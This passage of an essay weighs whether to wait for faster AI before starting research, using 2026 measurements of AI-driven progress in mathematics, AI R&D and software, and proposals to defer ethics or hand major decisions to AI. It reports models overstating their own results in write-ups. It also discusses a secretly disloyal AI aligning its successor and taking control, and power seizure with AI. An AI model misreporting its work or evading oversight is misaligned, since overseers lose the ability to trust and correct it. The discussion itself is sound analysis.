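- With none of the improvement, the company earns 1 in each period and pays 1.5, for a total of 0.5.
- With half of it, the company earns 1.5 on average in the later period, for a total of 1.

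Installing now is therefore better than waiting if the system can use more than a quarter of the improvement. A pilot that costs 0.2 and makes the company 30% better at using AI is also worth 1. In the good case, the company earns 3.9 and pays 1.5 for the installation. In the bad case, it loses only the 0.2 it spent on the pilot.

Tewari shows that greater uncertainty makes waiting and piloting more valuable, because the company can avoid bad outcomes, while the value of installing now depends only on the average. In the example, if AI were certain to earn 2 in the later period, waiting would be worth 0.5 instead of 0.75. A pilot is better than waiting only when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. For research, this supports running a short trial early and doing the expensive part once the tools have improved.

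In an essay for Forethought, Ord doubts that people can wait for the larger uncertainty about AI to clear up. He expects nobody to know when transformative AI will arrive until it is almost here, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible. He also criticises people who treat uncertainty as permission to plan around whichever date they prefer.

He uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, to show why a single date can mislead. The forecast was for AI that matches top experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. By US presidential term, the probabilities were 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for later dates. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

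The same problem affects a researcher who shelves a five-year project until transformative AI can do it. By Ord's estimate, the researcher has an 80% chance of still waiting when they could have finished the project without it. A researcher who needs only better coding tools may have a much shorter wait.

A postponed plan can also go out of date. Ord thinks that by 2035 different companies may lead AI and its core technology may have changed, so he is less keen on work that depends on the details of today's world. That includes research on particular models, such as the work on contest data in the LessWrong author's audit.

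Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for AI. He told Wiblin in August 2026 that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

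## How much AI had sped up research by 2026

Every version of the wait calculation needs a growth rate, and people who gave early advice about research mostly had to guess it. By the end of 2026, measurements were available for mathematics, AI research and software. These measurements differ enormously, and some of the most impressive are not growth rates.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians keep lists of open problems and largely agree on what counts as a solution, so their field has the clearest record. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them and checked when people or AI had resolved them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any previous year was four.

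Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single case, made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples.

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) estimated that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half would still be open a century after they were proposed. Some of djbinder's 100 problems had already been resolved before 2026, so the resolution of 32 more in six months implies a half-life of less than 11 months, under a hundredth of AI Impacts' estimate. The two lists differ, and AI Impacts warned of biases in its own, but djbinder's figures for 1992 to 2025 also imply that the yearly rate of resolution rose at least 68-fold.

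This is a jump between two levels, so it can't be used as g in the formula. It doesn't show how many problems will be solved in the next six months. The remaining problems may be harder, or AI may keep improving.

When AI solved a problem also depended on when a company decided to try it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions. A mathematician who had left one of those problems to AI therefore had about a 6% chance of getting a full solution that day. Anyone who had planned around the 45% success rate OpenAI announced earlier would have been far too optimistic.

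Lists of solved problems can also mislead when they are out of date. On a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier and nobody had updated the list (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

AI's results also relied on work by people who hadn't waited for faster tools. DePue, in *Cited by AGI*, counted 9,399 human authors in the bibliographies of OpenAI's manuscripts. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he recalls being astonished to find the trick, and two recent papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems.

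### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the 2026 results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the points where a certain function equals zero. These points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) describes how an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding result about what fraction of these points satisfy the hypothesis.

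Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. TechSpot quoted the number theorist James Maynard, who saw "no pathway" from Claude's approaches to a proof.

Less than 15 weeks later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. As a student, he had secretly planned to work on the problem decades later and tried to learn every tool it might require. In 2026 he was combining two very different ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the part of the real problem that most resembled that setting.

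Claude then supplied much of what was missing. The proof is derived from Stepanov's argument for a related problem. That argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, a construction from another part of number theory. The chain would have √X links for a sum over the first X whole numbers. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

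Alpöge's part fits the multiplicative model of research, in which people get more from AI if they already understand the problem. But it is only one case, and nobody knows whether Claude would have found the same route without him. The October results can't settle this either, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of them.

The proof overtook at least one earlier attempt. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a proof without AI and had shared his work with other mathematicians months before. His draft is more than 900 pages long, and he says it still has problems and is far from ready.

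### When a proof counts as finished

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had verified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the proof and the statement it proves.

Explaining the proof is taking longer. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein started a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The second draft, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that the guide doesn't prove (Rubinstein, 2026,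 *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Three days later there was a 76,000-line version of the Lean proof, less than 1/200 the length of the original.

Two months before the proof appeared, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems. But they wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

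If they are right, the finish-time test must include the time people need to understand the result. That time matters less when people find a proof themselves, because at least its author understands it by the end. Suppose mathematicians could prove and understand a theorem in 12 years, while an AI that arrives in 5 years could prove it almost at once. If people then need 3 years to understand the AI's proof, they still understand the theorem 4 years sooner by waiting. If they need 10, waiting gets them a proof 7 years sooner, but they understand the theorem 3 years later.

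Learning only that the Riemann hypothesis is true would have some value, because hundreds of papers and books work out what follows if it is. But mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true, and Tao said in March that they prize such problems partly because a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection between fields.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) thinks mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results could do many new things with them, some practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too. If AI can do that, practical uses needn't wait for people to understand the ideas, but the medallists' goal still wouldn't be met.

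AI also shifts some of the effort it saves onto other people. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, a protest against an AI problem-solving contest at Caltech, complains that mathematicians have to check and explain AI companies' results without pay or credit. The effort test should include that work.

### AI research

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI can do. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that when researchers gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them unaided in October, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

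The share doubled in seven months, but it can't keep doing so, because the next doubling would take it to 92%. This increase doesn't mean research became twice as fast, since people still had to do the other tasks.

METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. If the growth rate of a tool's speed doubles, the break-even length halves. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

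Epoch AI tested a less well-specified task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

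These findings are compatible. AI can already do most of the work of watching a training run, but there is much less evidence that waiting a few months will help a researcher who needs a new training method.

### Why faster coding produces fewer extra releases

In software, AI has sped up part of the job much more than it has increased final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match either.

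Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from extra processor cores, offers an explanation. If a share p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

A rise of 180% makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and a rise of 30% makes the whole process 1.3 times as fast. These figures fit the formula if coding is about 36% of the work. Even if coding took no time, the process would be only about 1.6 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.36)), because developers would still have to decide what to build, test it and get it approved.

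This calculation is rough because 180% is the top of a range and more activity isn't quite the same as more speed. If coding speed had only doubled, coding would have to be 46% of the work to produce the same rise in releases, and the limit would be about 1.9.

The same formula gives an upper limit for OpenAI's figures. The table assumes that all tasks within each kind of work are equally long, that agents finish their share instantly and that nobody has to check it.

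| Work at OpenAI | Share agents did unaided | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks of two to four hours, March | 23% | 1.3 times |
| Research tasks of two to four hours, October | 46% | 1.9 times |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 4.8 times |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% | 1.3 times |

The increase from the first row to the second over seven months is about 5% a month, which gives a break-even length of about 20 months. Real speed-ups were probably smaller, since people have to check the agents' work. But the limit on the speed-up rises faster as the share of work left to people shrinks. Increasing the agents' share from 46% to 92% would raise the limit from 1.9 times to 12.5 times.

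Amdahl's law also changes the rule for when to wait. If a job would take N months today and AI speeds up only the share p, the finish time after a delay s is

T(s) = s + N·[(1 − p) + p·e^(−gs)]

Waiting brings the finish forward only if the whole job would take longer than 1/(pg) with today's tools, where p is the share of the job that is coding and g is the continuous rate at which coding speeds up. If coding time halves every year, that threshold is 17 months for a job that is all coding and four years for one that is 36% coding.

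### Cost, speed and new abilities

The fastest growth rate in the record is for cost. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Taken as g, this gives a break-even length of

12/ln 13 = 4.7 months

Some costs have fallen faster still. The cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

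The 4.7 months apply only to jobs where a fixed budget limits the speed and the user can't switch models partway through. Suppose a library wants AI to index its archive, and the work would take 12 months at today's prices. If the library has to use one model throughout, it should wait about 4 months before starting, and it will finish in month 9. But most users can switch whenever a cheaper model comes out. If the library starts at once, spends the same amount every month and keeps switching to cheaper models, it will finish in month 6.

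Waiting still saves money. If the archive costs $13,000 to index today, it will cost about $1,000 in a year, which is a good reason to wait if nobody needs the index yet.

A lower price doesn't necessarily bring an answer sooner. If a model takes an hour to work through a problem and the price falls 13-fold, the user can afford 13 attempts at once, but each may still take an hour. The extra attempts help with an archive that the library can divide into thousands of parts, but much less with research in which each step depends on the last.

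We also can't predict from falling prices when AI will be able to do something new. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that the model found results for ten major open problems with about $2,000 of computing. Many universities could have paid even 13 times as much a year earlier, but they couldn't have bought such results, because no language model had solved even a somewhat famous problem until May 2026.

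### When an ability arrives suddenly

An astronomer in 1999 could predict fairly well from the price of computers when a simulation would take 26 months, but nobody could predict in this way when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams also reports that superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 AI or people would solve another of the Millennium problems, a set of famous problems with million-dollar prizes. According to the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, a week before the proof appeared forecasters still expected it in 2035.

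AI's underlying ability may still have grown smoothly. A problem stays open while a model gets from 10% to 90% of the way to a solution, and then one more improvement solves it. The August attempt was a sign of growing ability, but it didn't show how close a proof was.

Mathematics may also be unusual, because a computer can check a proof. Williams suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Nobody has comparable evidence for moral philosophy.

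The case for waiting changes if a much faster AI could arrive suddenly. Suppose a job takes five years by hand, and an AI that can do it in a month might appear at any time. Someone who starts now can hand the job to the AI when it appears. If that happens after one year, they get the result on the same day as someone who waited, but they have lost a year of work. If it happens after ten years, they have already had the result for five. Waiting never gets the result sooner, so it makes sense only as a way to save effort.

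How much effort waiting saves depends on the chance that AI solves the problem first. When famous problems had a half-life of 100 years, someone who spent five years on one had about a 3% chance that anyone else would solve it in that time. At the rate of late 2026, the chance would be at least 98%. A mathematician choosing a five-year project at the start of 2026 had good historical evidence for the 3% figure and could not reliably have foreseen the increase.

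## Proposals to leave ethics to future AI, 2025 and 2026

After more than two thousand years of argument, philosophers still disagree about which beings matter morally, how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and whether it is good to create extra happy lives. If much more capable AI arrives within decades, people could leave such questions to it and work on something else. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that some philosophy could wait for better minds, and in 2025 and 2026 several writers worked out how far to follow that advice.

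### The case for deferral

Delaney's *Is AI welfare work puntable?* sets out the argument for leaving to future AI the question of how people should treat AI systems that might be able to suffer or flourish. Answering it may require breakthroughs in the study of consciousness, which people are unlikely to make soon. Later AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human research within months or years, and it would have more kinds of possibly conscious AI to study. Most of the minds that the answer affects would not exist until then. On this view, people should first make AI safe and stop anyone from seizing power. They can then have AI research the question and adopt good policies before civilisation spreads into space.

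A rough calculation shows why early work might make so little difference. Suppose people would need 300 years to settle a moral question, and an AI that arrives in 12 years could settle it in one. If everyone waits for the AI, the answer comes after 13 years. If philosophers work on the question until the AI arrives, they do 4% of the work and bring the answer forward by about two weeks.

Waiting does not make the answer arrive sooner, so the case for it depends on the effort test. Waiting frees 12 years of philosophers' time, which they could spend on making the AI safe. The two-week figure also assumes the additive model of research. If the multiplicative model is right, early human understanding could be worth much more.

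The forum post *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* applies similar reasoning to ethics as a whole, for an AI that tries to do what its user intends. The post argues that even GPT-4 would understand most people's intentions well enough to pick a world without cancer or poverty, and that a superintelligence able to improve its own philosophical skills would be unlikely to understand ethics less well than GPT-4. But GPT-4's success with these easy cases is weak evidence about hard ones, because it is much easier to know that people want an end to cancer than to know whether they are right about, say, the moral status of insects.

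### A dilemma about superintelligence

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes and rejects a broader argument for deferral. According to this argument, people should work only on alignment now, because a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over and no other preparation will matter, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems itself.

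They agree that some work can wait. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand helps only the patients who need them before that happens. After that, AI's discoveries will far outnumber the chemist's.

One weakness of the dilemma is that it leaves out everything between its two outcomes. *Open strategic questions for digital minds*, a forum post about AI welfare, accepts that early work would matter little under a single superintelligence that is either benevolent or completely misaligned. It suggests that early work matters most if AI is partly aligned, or if many AIs and groups share power. In those cases, the values and rules that people give early systems could pass to later ones.

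The risk of takeover also reduces the value of other preparation. Someone who thinks misaligned AI has a 60% chance of taking over should still value preparation for the other 40%, but only about 0.4 times as much as someone who puts the risk at 1%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main objection is that a crisis may come before the AI that might know how to handle it. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while elections, treaties and human learning speed up much less. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

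The rule from the Project Uranus example is that a job can wait if AI will finish it before people need the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conditions show how waiting can fail, even if the later AI is as capable as its supporters hope.

### Problems that arrive before the help

AI may be able to disrupt public debate before anyone can use it to govern AI well. A small group might also use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company. People couldn't then ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because it is easier for AI to help people who already have some power than to seize power on its own.

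In some cases, people can postpone a problem until AI can help with it. Governments could agree, at least for a time, not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system. They could then consult superintelligence about who should own other star systems and what kinds of minds should live there. Such an agreement makes it safer to defer these moral questions, but governments have to negotiate it early.

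### Opportunities that close early

The best chance to deal with a problem may come long before the problem arises. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last major one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so a poor precedent could still be in force when space becomes far more valuable.

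Some solutions take a long time. Suppose a treaty takes six years to negotiate, useful AI arrives in ten years, and the world needs the treaty in twelve. Diplomats who wait for the AI will have two years to do six years' work. Unless AI can make the negotiations three times as fast, they should start by year six.

Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so earlier choices decide who will be in charge when superintelligence arrives. Different leaders will use it for different ends. They will also need to know enough to follow what is happening, and may not have time to learn it once events speed up.

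Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the United States and China promise to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whichever gets superintelligence first. Suppose each has an even chance, and the winner would otherwise control everything. Under the agreement, it keeps 80% and gives the other 20%. If both countries value power according to the square root of their share, the agreement is worth this much to each of them in advance:

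½(√0.8 + √0.2) = 0.67

Without the agreement, each country has a 50% chance of getting everything, which is worth 0.5, so both should sign. But once one country has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and honouring the agreement only 0.89. The agreement therefore has to be made before either country wins, and it has to bind the winner. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make such promises credible. The agreement also offers no gain to a country that values power in direct proportion to its share, since signing and not signing are both worth 0.5 to it.

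The same thing can happen inside a country. Nearly all Americans might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could take control, those people will have more reason to resist limits.

### Work that changes the help itself

Early work can also make AI useful sooner. Researchers can collect data and turn vague problems into well-defined questions for AI to work on. Governments can change purchasing and privacy rules that would stop officials from using the best models. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect events to move so fast that getting help even a few months earlier could be enormously useful.

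People can also influence what sort of advice AI gives. An AI adviser might flatter a politician and serve their narrow self-interest, or it might question the politician's views and refuse to help with a power grab. Developers already write specifications for how their models should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if it is instructed to uphold the US Constitution and obey the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. Developers can't leave it to a later AI to work out how sure a model must be before it refuses if the current one may get such an order first.

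It also matters who has access to superintelligent advice. It might be available only to the heads of AI companies, only to powerful people in one country, or to nearly everyone. If only a small group has it, the rest of society may find it hard to hold that group to account.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are willing to postpone work on nanotechnology and on technology that lets people reshape their own or their children's preferences. Both technologies will probably come late in the technological explosion, so preparing now has limited value. They still want a few people to become experts, in case these technologies affect other problems.

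Their conditions give the strongest reason not to postpone laws, agreements and decisions about how to build AI, and much less reason to hurry with the most abstract parts of ethics. A government may need rules for possibly conscious AI before anyone knows what consciousness is, but it can write cautious rules without a complete theory.

### What Delaney would still defer

Delaney proposes a similar division of labour. He would mostly leave the hard philosophical and technical work on AI welfare to later AI, but would start on strategy, policy and recruitment to the field now. He still sees some use for early philosophy, because interesting results attract researchers and help people choose better policies.

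His plan for deferral depends on a "long reflection", a period in which people and AI work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. This reflection might never happen. An AI or a small group could take power first and cause lock-in, where values or institutions become very hard to change. Or nobody might coordinate, and different groups could send out space probes carrying whatever values they started with.

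Delaney thinks the chance that later reflection will succeed makes early work a few times less valuable, but not hundreds of times less. For example, if there were a 75% chance that later AI would settle the question well whatever people did now, early work would keep a quarter of its value.

A future with a good reflection may also be far better than one without it. Delaney suggests valuing the first at 100 and the second at perhaps 5. If they are equally likely, making the worse future 1% better adds only 0.025 to the expected value. Raising the chance of a good reflection by one percentage point adds 0.95, or 38 times as much. That favours working to make the reflection happen over improving AI welfare in case it doesn't. But Delaney warns that a future without sound welfare policies might be much worse than no future at all, in which case improving it would be worth far more than in this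 example.

### Deferring research and handing over decisions

A government that asks AI how to treat digital minds and then votes on the answer has deferred the research but still makes the decision itself. Letting the AI set the policy hands over the decision too, and gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake because the policy can take effect without their approval.

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. In his everyday example of a decision handoff, he gives Claude a programming goal and accepts its choices about files and design unless he can see within two seconds that they are absurd. In his example of a trust handoff, taken from the *AI 2027* scenario, a company asks one AI to design and align its successor. If that AI is secretly disloyal, it and its successors could end up controlling the world.

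People can therefore end up trusting an AI before anyone gives it formal authority. If no person can check an AI's welfare research, a government that votes on it depends on the AI's honesty, and the vote protects only against errors that people can recognise.

### A proposal to hand over most major decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), whom Forethought identifies as Matthew Adelstein, proposes that AI eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including how to use resources in space and how to protect civilisation from new weapons. This goes much further than deferring research. He argues that AI could be more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with events.

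The change could be gradual. He suggests giving economic and political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they would make nearly all decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if every AI instance had a vote, most power would go to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

Bentham's Bulldog would first require AI to meet six conditions.

| Condition | What people should look for |
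|---|---|
| Alignment | good behaviour when the AI could get away with misbehaving, or tools that reveal its motives |
| Philosophical aptitude | a real interest in moral truth, and work that philosophers judge better than that of the best people |
| No lock-in | willingness to change its values in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | preferences that stay stable unless there is a good reason to change them |
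| Intelligence | enough for the decisions in question, and far beyond people's before it makes most of them |
| Testing | success at lower-stakes work such as running a company, then a period of advising people on major decisions |

He says that current models fail the coherence condition. Whether any AI could meet the condition on philosophy is the subject of his follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*

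### Why not keep today's values?

Bentham's Bulldog would also be unhappy with a superintelligence that only carried out present human values. Past societies tortured criminals, fought unnecessary wars and oppressed people because of their race, sex or religion. If any of them had locked in its values, those errors might have lasted indefinitely. He thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first society without serious errors. His examples of possible errors are neglecting the suffering of wild animals and, in future, of digital minds.

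He gives population ethics as a case where we could lose almost everything by making a mistake. Totalism is the view that a population's value is its total welfare. Under critical-level theories, an extra life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold. A future designed to maximise total welfare might contain enormous numbers of lives below that threshold, and could be worse than nothing under a critical-level theory.

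If there are moral facts, he wants AI to find them and act on them. If there are none, he wants it to compromise between the views people would hold after ideal reflection. For instance, if half of people would end up as totalists, totalism would get half the votes in an imaginary parliament of moral theories.

He guesses that a future based on compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible future. If people stay in charge, he expects a future with no moral guidance, which he guesses would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise, and so less than 1% of the value of the best.

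His argument depends heavily on these guesses. Suppose a successful handoff produces the best future and a failed one is worth nothing. If the human-run future is worth 1% of the best, handing over is the better bet once its chance of success exceeds 1%. If the human-run future is worth half as much as the best, the chance has to exceed 50%. Both thresholds rise if failure could be worse than nothing. Nobody has evidence that would settle which of these values is closer to the truth.

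The essay is mainly about whether to hand over decisions, not when. Its numbers favour waiting, since another decade of testing that raised the chance of success from 80% to 81% would be worthwhile unless the delay reduced the future's value by more than about 1%. But Bentham's Bulldog worries that some actions to prevent a handoff in the short term could prevent it permanently.

### Objections to the handoff

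Many people would object to AI taking power away from them, even if it governed well. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds will probably be digital, so denying them power would disenfranchise far more beings. He also suggests a compromise in which people keep the solar system and AI governs more distant regions. He thinks democratic participation may be valuable only because it leads to better decisions. People who believe they have a right to a say in how they are governed reject that claim, so he would need another argument to persuade them.

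A reader might also accept his complaint about locking in current values but not want to live under whatever AI concludes. He answers that values will change greatly over long periods anyway, and that without deliberate reflection, he expects the values that spread most effectively to win, good or not. So it is unreasonable to compare AI's conclusions with a future in which human values never change. But not all change is equally acceptable. People can argue with their children and reject some new ideas, but they may have no such influence over a superintelligence.

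AI that only gives advice would seem to offer many of the same benefits with less risk, but Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting an amateur veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. He also expects people to reject advice about the moral errors they are most attached to. The comparison assumes that the better player is on the amateur's side. If people are unsure whether an AI shares their aims, a veto may block a good decision, but it may also prevent a disaster.

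Whoever builds the AI might use the handoff to seize power. He proposes an international project, strict rules on who can build such systems, or a requirement that AI from several companies agree on a plan before governments carry it out. One reader replied that these measures mostly concern how AI starts out. Anyone who could secretly alter it after the handoff would gain control of every institution at once.

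The handoff might also be impossible to undo. Bentham's Bulldog points out that leaving people in charge can lead to permanent mistakes too. If the handoff comes early, he wants a legal process that lets people take power back. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a 2026 forum post, says AI is likely enough to return decisions to people that humanity should keep its decision-making institutions intact. Even with those institutions, a legal right to take power back would help only if AI respected it or people could still enforce it.

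### What remains of the wait calculation

The 1999 model relied on five assumptions that suited a computer simulation. The table shows which of them carry over to the argument for deferring AI welfare research and to the other two arguments.

| Assumption | Deferring AI welfare research | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Bentham's Bulldog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount of work is fixed | keeps it | keep it for drug searches, but not where delay makes the job harder or impossible | drops it, because AI keeps revising its values |
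| Tools improve whatever the worker does | drops it, because people must first make AI safe | drop it, because early work affects when help comes and what it is like | drops it, because people must build AI that reflects on morality |
| The worker can't upgrade midway | hardly needs it, because AI does almost all the work | drop it, because AI can use earlier data and well-defined questions | drops it, because AI takes on more decisions as it improves |
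| Only a complete result has value | keeps it | drop it, because even a temporary agreement can help | drops it, because AI might decide better than people without solving ethics |
| The output is the same whoever produces it | keeps it | drop it, because advisers with different characters give different advice | drops it, because AI may accept conclusions that people would reject |

The last assumption is the hardest to defend for a moral question. A reader of Delaney's post doubted that even millions of years of AI research would solve AI welfare. AI would still have to choose between theories of consciousness, welfare and moral status, or divide its confidence among them. If reasonable people still disagreed, its conclusion would be one very well-argued opinion among others. Two careful inquiries into ethics might reach different answers, unlike two runs of the same simulation.

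## Whether better AI will speed up moral philosophy

A simulation runs faster on a faster computer because the computer carries out every step. Better AI will shorten an inquiry into ethics only if it is also better at ethics, and progress in other fields doesn't guarantee that. AI's 2026 results in mathematics came in a field where a computer can check the answer.

### Checking the answer

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its axioms, and a programmer can test a program on examples with known results. Nobody has a comparable test for the claim that it is good to create extra happy lives. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls the question of whether such claims are true "conceptual". People have no correct answer to consult and no agreed method for finding one, but they can still make progress by weighing arguments.

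Models are harder to train in ethics than in mathematics. When developers teach a model mathematics, they can have it try a problem many times and automatically reward the attempts that reach the right answer. In ethics, they have to reward answers that a person or another model considers good, so the model can earn rewards by being persuasive or agreeing with its judge as well as by reasoning well.

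It is also hard to know when a question in moral philosophy has been settled. The Lean community certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after he released it, but no group of philosophers could do the same for a theory of which beings matter morally.

### When nobody knows how much work is left

The 1999 model assumes that the worker knows N, the time the job would take with today's tools. Suppose that AI's speed at moral philosophy doubles every five years, which gives a break-even length of 7.2 years. Suppose also that a moral question would take either 10 years or 1,000 years at today's speed, with equal probability. In the model without upgrades, the average finish time depends only on the average of N, which is 505 years, so the best delay on average is

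7.2 × ln(505/7.2) ≈ 31 years

| Start | Finish if the question needs 10 years | Finish if it needs 1,000 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| now | year 10 | year 1,000 | 505 years |
| after 2.4 years, best for the short job | year 9.6 | year 724 | 367 years |
| after 31 years, best on average | year 31 | year 45 | 38 years |
| after 36 years, best for the long job | year 36 | year 43 | 39 years |
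| now, always switching to the newest AI | year 6.3 | year 36 | 21 years |

The best time to start depends almost entirely on the possibility that the question is long. If it turns out to be short, people who waited 31 years get the answer about 21 years later than they could have. But if they can keep switching to newer AI, starting at once gives the earliest finish whatever N is, so they don't need to know N.

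The formula fails if the inquiry has no end. Each tenfold increase in N adds 16.6 years to the best delay, so the delay grows without limit as N does. The proof that nobody should wait forever assumed a finite job. An endless job never finishes, whenever it starts, so we can't choose a start date by comparing finish times.

A deadline makes the problem manageable again. Epoch AI's model covers training runs, which also have no natural end, and assumes the developer wants to get as much done as possible by a fixed date. Applied to ethics, the model implies that people should start 7.2 years before they need an answer, or immediately if they can upgrade their tools as they work. This assumes that an unfinished inquiry has some value, contrary to the 1999 model.

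The inquiry might also end without anyone noticing. Wei Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, compares philosophy to a theoretical computer that can keep revising its output. The computer has solved a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its last version is correct, but someone watching can never be sure that the last change has happened. In this case N is finite, but nobody can observe it.

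A long period without revisions would be some evidence that an answer is final. Suppose there is an even chance that an answer is already final, and that philosophers revise unfinished answers once every 50 years on average. After 150 years without a revision, the chance that the answer is final rises to 95%. An AI that worked 100 times as fast could provide the same evidence in 18 months, but only if it would notice a mistake, because an AI with a blind spot would also leave a wrong answer unchanged.

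One reader suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking whether they kept agreeing. Dai answered that the models might all fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought to test.

### Routes to philosophical skill without an answer key

In a 2026 guest essay for Forethought, "Can AI do philosophy?", Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. He doesn't say when this might happen. He also thinks AI would probably get closer to the right answers than people do, even if it didn't reach them.

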